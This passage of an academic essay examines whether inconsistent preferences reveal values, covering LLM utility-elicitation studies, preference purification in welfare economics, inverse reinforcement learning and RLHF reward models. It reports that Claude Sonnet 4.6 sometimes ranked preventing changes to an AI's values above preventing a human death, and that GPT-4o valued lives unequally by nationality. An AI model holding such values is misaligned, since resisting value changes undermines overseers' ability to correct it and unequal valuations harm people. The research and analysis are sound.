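Some AI researchers also treat coherence as a mark of having values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether large language models merely repeat opinions or have value systems of their own. They presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers put the options in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, which gives

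P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92% of the time.

Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge were more coherent by several measures. They chose more decisively, and utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted more of the others. Circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". Some of these values were alarming. By their calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

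The low rate of circles is limited evidence of coherence, because many of the comparisons are easy. Almost any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid strike. Tversky and others found circles in people by using options that were close in value and differed in several respects, which is a much stronger test than a mixed list of outcomes.

Davidson would have had a more basic objection. He thought that Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in written conversation, could not show that the computer meant anything by its words. To judge that, an interpreter would need to see how the computer deals with other speakers and with objects in a shared world. Davidson wrote that the test fails "because it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", and a one-letter answer allows even less. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict a model's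 utilities from its internal activity, but Davidson held that "ends, or strategies, can be represented in the system" without the system having those ends. His objection may be weaker against current models that carry out long tasks and see the results.

### Option order and framing

Even some of the best models in Mazeika and colleagues' study sometimes answered "A" whichever option came first. The researchers interpreted this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o, for instance, always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. The fitted utilities predicted the models' other choices better when the researchers averaged the two orders, which counted such answers as a tie.

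This is good evidence that the answers aren't meaningless, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. One test would be to offer GPT-4o $3,100 instead of $3,000. If it still answered "A" in both orders, it would have a gap, which the fitted formula can't represent because it gives every outcome an average utility. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but someone who is indifferent between all options also has complete preferences.

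Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries and let it answer that it had no preference. It gave that answer for every pair. When they removed the option, an unequal ranking reappeared. They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the question, which undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a settled preference for some nationalities. But the neutral answer could be constructed too, since a model may have learned in training that it is the acceptable answer.

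Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held across translation, typing errors, new labels and different phrasings of the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the task instead. Five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall rankings of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for a typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no task.

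These models look much like the people in Vlaev's account, with rankings that broadly agree across contexts but differ in detail. Trhlik and colleagues did not establish whether the models' preferences changed or the models were guessing what a user writing a school essay would want. If they were guessing, the differences don't show that their own preferences are incoherent, just as a ghostwriter who expresses different views for different clients need not have incoherent preferences.

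*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. This effect of context need not be incoherent, because buying a treat differs from making an ordinary purchase.

### Predicting a model's other choices

If a model has a value, its answers should extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with 100 "ladders", each made up of one of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, three better versions of it and three worse ones. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. As the versions improved, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them.

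On average, the 16 model configurations passed this test in 59.5% of cases, although they almost always ranked the versions correctly when comparing them directly. Larger models were not clearly better. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test counts even a single small dip as a failure, so some failures may be noise. But a model that completely ignores the improvements passes, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its response to the improvements was also unusually flat. The scores are therefore an imperfect measure of coherence, although they show that a good fit to one set of choices leaves many inconsistencies undetected.

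Zhou and Ackerman (2026) raise a more serious problem in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94.4% of choices not used to build the rankings. Then they asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Texts written for a high-ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work.

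A conscientious translator might also do equally good work whoever benefits, so this doesn't prove that the models value nothing. But people who value something usually treat it as a reason to act, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of that here. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games, where preferences inferred from models' answers to questions mispredicted what the models did in the final round, most consistently how much money they won for themselves. So coherent answers seem to be weak evidence of values unless they fit what the model does elsewhere, the wider pattern that Davidson thought an interpreter needed.

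### Why incoherence can't be essential to every value

Even if having preferences requires some coherence, incoherence could still be essential to every value. Davidson's argument allows for scattered mistakes, so each value could come with a small inconsistency of its own.

We can explain the renter's circular preferences only because she wants space, a short commute and nature, and ranks the flats consistently by each. If her ranking by size were also circular, we would have no reason to say she wants space. To explain circular preferences as a conflict of values, an interpreter has to find some order in the values that conflict. Some of the renter's ordinary desires must therefore be consistent, but this doesn't require a perfectly rational agent hidden inside her.

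Incoherence may still be unavoidable in some values, such as the vague desire for tasteful fixtures. In other cases the incoherence comes from having two values at once. Agamemnon, for example, would know what to do if he cared only about his fleet or only about his daughter.

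## Whether consistent preferences can be recovered from inconsistent ones

Welfare economists who practise preference purification hope to find much more order in a person's values than an interpreter needs to make sense of her. They model the biases that affect her choices, subtract their effects, and treat what remains as her real interests. If this worked for every inconsistency, a person's incoherence could always be separated from her values.

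### A misread tariff and a canteen counter

It works well for some mistakes about price. Suppose a household uses 3,000 units of electricity a year and can choose between two tariffs.

| Tariff | Price per unit | Yearly charge | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20p | £200 | £800 |
| B | 25p | None | £750 |

A customer who compares only the unit prices will choose A and pay £50 more than she needs to. An economist can identify the mistake, include the yearly charge, and conclude that she prefers B. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise purification in general but accept it in cases like this. The electricity is the same under both tariffs, and we can safely assume that she would rather pay less for it, so the right answer doesn't depend on how she felt when she chose.

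Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a harder case famous. Canteen customers tend to take whichever food is most prominent on the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, and who would pay slightly extra for his choice each time. Thaler and Sunstein want the manager to arrange the counter so that customers are better off "as judged by themselves", meaning judged by the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

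Suppose Joe cares about pleasure and health. Cake scores 8 for pleasure and 2 for health, and fruit scores 2 for pleasure and 8 for health. Whichever food is at the front draws his attention to its best feature, so he gives that feature more weight.

| At the front | Weight on pleasure | Weight on health | Cake | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Fruit | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

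To subtract the effect of the display, we need to know what weights Joe would use without it. If his true weight on pleasure is 0.55, he really prefers cake, and if it is 0.45, he really prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues discuss a model by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer that can recover such weights from enough of a consumer's choices. But the model assumes that the consumer has fixed true weights, which prominent features distort, so we can't use it to find out whether Joe has any.

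Joe may well agree that the position of the food shouldn't matter, but he can't tell from this which choice was the mistake. The same difficulty arises in a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a snack for the following week. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but that doesn't show that the workers should have chosen an apple over a chocolate bar.

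### A rational agent in a faulty shell

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification relies on an odd picture of the mind, in which a person is a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, poor calculation and weak self-control. On this picture, the economist's job is to recover the inner agent's preferences.

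They object that psychologists have found no such agent. We can explain why Joe chooses cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday by what caught his attention each day. Calling one of these patterns of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Kahneman had similarly argued in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which evolved later. Infante and colleagues suggest that deliberate thinking may mainly help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. If so, we have no particular reason to expect that deliberate thinking could produce a complete ranking by itself, as it would need to if it were the inner agent.

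They also imagine a version of Joe without his limitations, called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his values don't determine how to weigh one against the other, perfect reasoning won't either. He may still feel drawn to the food at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If rationality still requires him to have a complete ranking, he would have to make up a preference, and it is hard to see why that should count as what Joe wanted all along.

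This is a good argument against assuming that perfect reasoning always produces a ranking. But Infante and colleagues stipulate that Joe's values leave the choice open, so we can't learn from the thought experiment how many real customers are like him.

### Purification without the inner agent

Hausman replied that economists can purify preferences without believing in an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can then say he would choose fruit if he were rational. Our evidence is his concerns and regrets, and we don't need a theory of which part of his mind produced them.

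Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding details to Joe's story. He also cares about small pleasures and thinks life has a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror. But if he had come to the canteen without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. If we asked him which of these moods represents his true self, his answer might also depend on whether he was at the mirror or at the counter.

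Each side seems to be right about a different kind of person. If Joe regrets choosing cake wherever he is and never regrets choosing fruit, his attitudes favour fruit, and Hausman can say so without assuming an inner agent. If Joe's regrets change with his surroundings, they don't determine which he prefers. We would have to find out which of these is true of him.

The philosopher Lukas Beck gives a more general account of purification without an inner agent, which Fumagalli (2025) cites with approval in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how a person arrived at her attitudes (for instance, by reasoning correctly), from structural rationality, which depends only on whether her attitudes fit together. An inner agent is necessary only if purified preferences have to come from a particular reasoning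 process. Beck instead defines them as the preferences the person would have if she were structurally rational and her attitudes were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones.

The difficulty is that several consistent versions may be equally close to the original. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes this means choosing fruit, but also intends to have cake. He could become consistent by giving up either the cake or the aim of staying healthy, and each takes one change. The renter has the same problem with her three flats. Beck suggests breaking such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health is usually good for them.

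This is reasonable for Beck's purpose of estimating a person's welfare. Like Hausman, he treats preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, and other evidence can be relevant too. But the tiebreaker doesn't come from Joe's own attitudes, so it doesn't show that his incoherence can be separated from his values.

Fumagalli more ambitiously defends the view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying her informed preferences, which are those she can form from accurate information and considered judgement. These preferences needn't be perfectly informed or consistent. He argues that inconsistencies are rarely widespread enough to stop economists from reconstructing them. Economists can start from the transitive core of a person's choices. They can also use eye-tracking to check whether she looked at all the options, or factual questions to check whether she understood them.

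When these methods don't give an exact answer, they may still set upper and lower limits. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who already owned a coffee mug typically wanted about $7 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at about $3. Suppose one person would give both answers, depending on the question. We could then say with some confidence that she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $8 to the mug, but we couldn't say whether she prefers the mug to $5.

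Fumagalli thinks critics exaggerate how often preferences are ambiguous, and limits like these support him. He also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed the problem. This is good evidence that people want to be consistent, but weaker evidence that they already had one consistent ranking, unless they tend to revise in the same direction whenever someone raises the question.

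A person's true preferences may themselves depend on context. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists can accept this and still use true preferences as their standard. Before correcting a choice that varies with context, they have to find out why it varies. If Joe took the cake because a pillar hid the fruit, they can correct his choice. If he prefers cake at parties and fruit at his desk, correcting his choice would override a true preference.

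*The view from manywhere* departs further from purification by proposing that economists focus less on measuring a person's welfare and more on her ability to confront the different judgements she makes about it. Joe could then consider the reasons for cake while at the mirror and the reasons for fruit while at the counter. That might help him make up his mind, but he could form a new preference rather than recover one he already had.

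### The precision fallacy

Thoma's objection to purification concedes more than that of Infante and colleagues. She grants that rational people have consistent preferences, and that purified preferences need not already exist inside anyone. Thoma still concludes that purification often has nothing to find. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person's interests, as she herself sees them, depend on her desires, commitments and other motivations. Her preferences are supposed to track these.
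2. These attitudes are often fuzzy. She may have a vague desire, such as the renter's desire for tasteful fixtures. Nothing may settle how much one desire counts against another. Or she may have no settled attitude to risk.
3. Fuzzy attitudes can lead her to form inconsistent preferences, or to choose differently in different contexts.
4. Rationality may require her to become precise, because otherwise she is vulnerable to sure losses such as those in a money pump.
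5. However, the axioms require only that she adopt some consistent ranking, and her attitudes may fit several.
6. So until she settles on one, no single consistent ranking is hers, and her welfare may be partly indeterminate.

The fallacy is to conclude from the fourth step that economists can already measure her welfare precisely. Similarly, a club's rules may require it to elect a treasurer, but nobody can look up who the treasurer is before the election.

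Thoma distinguishes two ways of becoming precise. The renter could sharpen her desire, for instance by adopting an exact definition of "tasteful". Or she could keep her vague desire and arbitrarily pick a dividing line whenever she has to choose. Thoma thinks the second fits better with economists' promise to help people achieve their own ends, because it doesn't treat the desire as a mistake. But if the renter only picks a line, her welfare may remain indeterminate even though she can now choose consistently, because the flat just below her line might have suited her equally well.

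Suppose someone keeps changing her mind between two flats, nothing in her attitudes favours either, and changing costs her nothing. She may be irrational, but she isn't acting against her interests, so an adviser who pushes her towards one flat isn't correcting a mistake. The adviser's own values may also influence which flat he recommends. Thoma observes that advocates of nudging tend to assume that consumers really prefer the healthier option. There may be good reasons to promote health, but they are separate from the claim that consumers really want the healthier option, which may be false.

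The argument seems sound, but how much it rules out depends on how often people's attitudes are fuzzy. Thoma's evidence for how often this happens is mainly examples that most readers will recognise. It can be hard to tell a person whose attitudes really are fuzzy from one who has not yet thought carefully about them.

### Two ways to repair the Allais choices

The Allais choices are a good test because a person who makes them can become consistent in two ways that seem equally available. Leonard Savage, who developed one of the main versions of expected utility theory, violated his own axioms when he first considered the choices. He later listed the prizes by lottery ticket.

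| Tickets | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Savage had preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. He saw from the table that only the first eleven tickets matter, and that on those tickets gamble 1 is the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 is the same as gamble 4. To be consistent, he had to choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4.

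Savage asked himself whether he would exchange a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept gamble 1, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and felt that he had "corrected an error". As Infante and colleagues point out, his question was a third choice, and he trusted his reaction to it more than his reactions to the first two. Someone else might trust her reaction to gambles 3 and 4, where an 11% chance feels almost the same as a 10% chance and the larger prize is five times the smaller. She would then keep gamble 4 and switch from gamble 1 to gamble 2, and her choices would satisfy the axioms as his do.

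Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker have proposed a method for choosing between the repairs. They had in mind a doctor who must select a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers. Under this theory, people can give a probability more or less weight than its actual size. The doctor then replaces those weights with the actual probabilities and calculates each treatment's expected utility.

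We can try this on someone who made Savage's original choices. Suppose her utilities for nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 1 and 1.3, and she weights chances of 10%, 11% and 99% as 0.19, 0.20 and 0.91. In gamble 2, the weight on the smaller prize is the weight for winning at least that much minus the weight for winning the larger prize, or 0.91 − 0.19 = 0.72.

| Gamble | Value with her weights | Value with actual probabilities |
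|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 × 1.3 + 0.72 × 1 = 0.97 | 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.19 × 1.3 = 0.25 | 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.13 |

With her own weights, she prefers gambles 1 and 4, as Savage did. After the correction she prefers 2 and 4, which is the opposite of his repair. (If the larger prize had a utility below 1.1, the correction would give 1 and 3.)

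The method produces a definite answer only because it treats her extra weight on certainty as an error. Infante and colleagues ask what error she has made. The experimenter told her the probabilities, and if asked how likely a 1% event was, she would say 1%. She may just care about being certain to win. Or, if Thoma's conjecture is right, she may have no settled attitude to risk for the method to recover.

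But the doctor still has to treat the patient. Infante and colleagues suggest saying that she regularises the data, meaning that she makes it fit the model she needs to use. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment might have to assign a single address to someone with two homes. The doctor can reasonably act on a consistent model of her patient's preferences without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

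### The self-torturer

Quinn's self-torturer is a harder case, because he has to find a stopping point among hundreds of nearly identical options. In Quinn's 1990 paper, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, in steps so small that he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he can try out the settings, then either stay where he is or receive $10,000 to move up one step permanently.

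Each step seems worth taking, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. But by setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return the money to go back to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it and the first to the last, so his preferences form a circle. To purify them, an economist would have to say at which step the added pain first outweighs $10,000.

Quinn proposed that the man choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will want to take one more step when he gets there. To find a stopping point, he can compare settings that are far enough apart to feel different. But the result can depend on which series of settings he compares, and nothing he cares about makes one series better than another. If he compares 0, 200, 400 and so on and likes 200 best, 200 seems a sensible place to stop, but he might have chosen 150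 or 300 if he had compared 0, 150, 300 and so on.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in 1997 that the man is wrong to think no single step makes his pain worse. If he starts with no pain and ends in agony, some steps must make it worse, even if he can't tell by comparing one step with the next. On this view, he resembles the customer who overlooked the yearly charge, and better information about his pain would correct some of his preferences. But even if he learned exactly how much pain each step added, he would still have to decide how much pain $10,000 was worth.

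In 2012 Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman proposed that the man has a vague goal, such as living a life without much pain. No single step defeats that goal, so it isn't irrational to take any one of them, but he is irrational if he takes so many that he fails to achieve the goal. This explains why he can't find a step that is clearly the mistake. It also leaves him free to stop at any of a range of settings.

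His incoherence can therefore be partly separated from his values. By his own standards, ending at 1,000 is a mistake, and an adviser who persuaded him to stop well before then would be helping him get what he wants. But the adviser would have no basis for telling him that his true preference was to stop at 217.

### When only an inconsistent ranking is faithful

Thoma's argument does not cover people whose desires are perfectly clear but fit only an inconsistent ranking. She gives no example of such a person, but the ice-cream eater comes close to being one, since he has an exact rule of taking the tastier dessert unless it is more than 50 points worse for reflux.

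An economist could make him consistent by changing the threshold. At 75 points, he would always take the tastier dessert, and below 25, he would always take the one that causes less reflux. Both rules produce a transitive ranking, but he accepts neither. A fixed exchange rate between flavour and reflux would not reproduce his preferences either. Each dessert's flavour score equals its reflux score, so any fixed rate would rank the desserts by flavour alone, by reflux alone, or as all equal.

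Someone could reply that his threshold is only a rule of thumb, and that he really wants pleasure without too much discomfort. If he agreed, his would be an ordinary case of unsettled trade-offs. If he insisted that he cared about the threshold itself, purification would replace part of what he values, even though his attitudes were entirely clear.

### Keeping only what holds across contexts

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method that does not require a complete ranking. An economist using it first discards choices that clearly rest on a mistake. In Bernheim's later version, a choice is a mistake when the person misunderstood the options, given the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. From the remaining choices, the economist ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.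 Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends the method as a way of respecting people's own views of their interests.

Suppose the canteen also sells stale rolls. The table gives Joe's choices when he has only two foods to choose from.

| Pair | Cake displayed better | Fruit displayed better | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake or roll | Cake | Cake | Cake above roll |
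| Fruit or roll | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit above roll |
| Cake or fruit | Cake | Fruit | None |

If Joe once took a roll because he misunderstood its "baked today" label, the economist can ignore that choice. His choices between cake and fruit involve no such misunderstanding, so the economist keeps both choices and leaves the two foods unranked.

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, asks why a measure of welfare should ignore context when people's choices depend on it. This would be a serious objection if the method were meant to uncover hidden true preferences. Thoma answers that it can instead be used to learn about the desires behind people's choices. Someone who makes the same choice in every context probably has desires that clearly favour it. If her choices vary and she hasn't made a mistake, her desires may permit either option, and the context may have determined which one she chose.

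The method can't produce a circular ranking as long as the person also chooses from all the options at once. In a circle, every option has another ranked above it. Whichever option she picks from the full set, the one ranked above it was also available, so the method no longer ranks that one above her pick.

For example, the ice-cream eater's preferences among double-fudge, double chocolate and pistachio form a circle, but he takes the pistachio when all three are available. Two rankings therefore remain, pistachio above double-fudge and double-fudge above double chocolate. Pistachio and double chocolate are unranked because he has chosen each when he could have had the other. The result has no circles, but it is not transitive and leaves out a comparison that he understands and endorses.

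Bernheim and Rangel's approach therefore preserves the judgements that people act on consistently, without inventing others. But if a bias affects someone's choices in every context and the economist doesn't recognise it as a mistake, the approach preserves the biased ranking too. Observing more contexts may also leave fewer rankings, since one unexplained exception is enough to remove a ranking.

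Thoma reports that the approach can still guide policy where people's interests are clear, and that Bernheim and others have applied it to default options in pension plans. It does not determine whether the canteen manager should put cake or fruit at the front of the counter, although she has to put something there. She could choose the fruit because it is healthier. Thoma accepts that policymakers may appeal to values such as health when people's own attitudes don't settle a choice, but she thinks they should do so openly and under democratic control, without claiming only to give people what they already prefer.

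## What an AI can learn about values from inconsistent people

The canteen manager can ask Joe how he feels about the cake. An AI system often has less information, such as a record of what someone did or which of two answers she clicked on. Developers have two main ways to infer values from such records. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her behaviour. Reward modelling fits scores to people's choices between pairs of AI outputs. With either method, the developer has to assume something about how people make mistakes, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions about what people value.

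### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's early version, from 2000, looked for a reward function that made the person's behaviour better than the alternatives. Most later versions allow for random mistakes by treating the probability of each action as proportional to e raised to the power of its value.

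This doesn't help with systematic mistakes. Suppose a dieter eats cake on nine days out of ten and regrets it every time. The program will infer that she values eating cake about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than refusing it. Another year of observation will only strengthen that inference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could learn a person's irrationality along with her values. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skills, biases and lapses. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

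p(R) = π

In the easiest version of the task, the program already knows the policy perfectly and only has to split it into a planner and a reward.

Even so, it can't find a unique answer. Take a man who always refuses cake.

| His planner | His reward | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses what he wants most | He dislikes cake | Refuses |
| Chooses what he wants least | He loves cake | Refuses |
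| Refuses cake whatever he wants | Anything at all | Refuses |
| Usually puts long-term aims first | He likes cake but cares more about his health | Refuses |

The third row gives the general proof. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what the man does. Every reward function therefore fits his behaviour, and watching him for longer can't rule any of them out.

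This could harm him. Regret here is the difference between the best result he could have had and the result he gets, both measured by his own reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the program does on his behalf, his regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits his behaviour.

The man in this example is perfectly consistent, so incoherence doesn't cause the problem. But a program could assume that a consistent person's choices reflect his values. With Joe, who takes whichever food is at the front, it has to decide which choices to attribute to his planner. He may want fruit and get distracted by cake, want cake and get distracted by fruit, or want whatever is in front of him. His incoherence can be separated from his values only if his attitudes favour one of the first two accounts. His choices at the counter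 can't settle this, because they fit all three.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
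2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One combines a planner that does whatever the man does with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for everything else.
3. So these absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit.
4. A sensible pair has to contain much more information, such as exactly how strong each of his biases is in each situation.
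5. So a program that prefers simple explanations will prefer the absurd pairs to the sensible one.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language that gave the sensible pair a one-character name, but that would build the answer into the language. The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it partly by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational. For instance, when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices in 1974, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

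Simplicity also fails to rule out a pair that reverses the sensible one. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that does with each reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If we reverse both what the man wants and how he plans, the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only two minus signs longer. Suppose the sensible account is that he wants to be healthy and plans well except when he is tired. On the reversed account, he wants to be ill, so an AI that believed it would try to help him by making him ill. This account explains his usual good health as the result of bad planning, and the foolish things he does when tired as his rare successes.

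Nobody would believe the reversed account, because we assume people are usually trying to get what they want and often succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Such assumptions are about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can learn them from observation alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

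Davidson's interpreter also makes an assumption, that a person's attitudes mostly make sense. That is enough to dismiss the reversed account, but not to decide whether Joe really wants cake or fruit. To decide that, a program would need more specific assumptions, for instance that regret is a sign of error, or that Joe's regrets at the mirror count for more than his regrets at the counter. Hausman and the critics of purification disagreed on these points.

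### Looking beyond behaviour

The result is about behaviour alone, and that includes the man's answer when asked what he wants, since a planner could produce that answer whatever he wanted. But a program that assumes people usually answer honestly can learn a lot by asking.

A program might also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and stays in the game instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases but reasons differently, so a program that could follow her reasoning could determine whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob.

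An AI would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards, and the research on value signals suggests this is hard.

Other researchers have built programs that learn a person's biases and rewards together. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, the pattern Ainslie described. If a program models the woman who plans early nights and then stays up to watch television as a hyperbolic discounter, it can use her broken plans to estimate both her impatience and how much she values television and rest. But the programmer has decided in advance that her impatience is a flaw in her planning and not something she values.

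Other researchers submitted a less restrictive method to a 2019 conference. It starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjusts it to fit someone whose mistakes are systematic. This still requires the fairly weak normative assumption that people are close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let an AI infer people's values, and their theorem does not rule this out.

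### Turning comparisons into a score

Developers of language models more often ask people to compare outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

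P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 0.85, it predicts they will choose A 70% of the time, and if it is higher by 2.2, 90% of the time. The program applied the same rule for random mistakes to the dieter.

Because each answer gets a single number, the scores always form a transitive ranking. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If the model scores A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C, then A scores 1.7 above C. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose A over C about 84% of the time, but they do so only 30% of the time.

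The best fit gives all three answers the same score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a theorem that a model with unlimited data, free to give each answer any score, will rank the answers by their average win rate against the others. In this cycle, every answer wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so each averages 50%. The average training penalty for wrong predictions is 0.69 per comparison with equal scores, and 0.86 with the scores that fit two of the three pairs perfectly.

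The model therefore predicts that people will split evenly on every pair, as it would if they were all tossing coins, so it can't distinguish strong, conflicting preferences from indifference. Adding a near-copy of C to the answers also breaks the tie. B now comes first, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed, because it beats two of its three rivals and wins 57% of the time on average, while C wins 50% and A wins 43%. The renter had the same problem when she awarded points for position.

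### Nash learning

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose replacing the single score with a model that takes two answers and estimates how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. Because it compares answers in pairs, the model can represent a cycle. They then look for a policy whose answers do at least as well as any other policy's when people compare them. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

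In the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. A system that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C in 70% of comparisons, but no system beats the equal mixture more than half the time.

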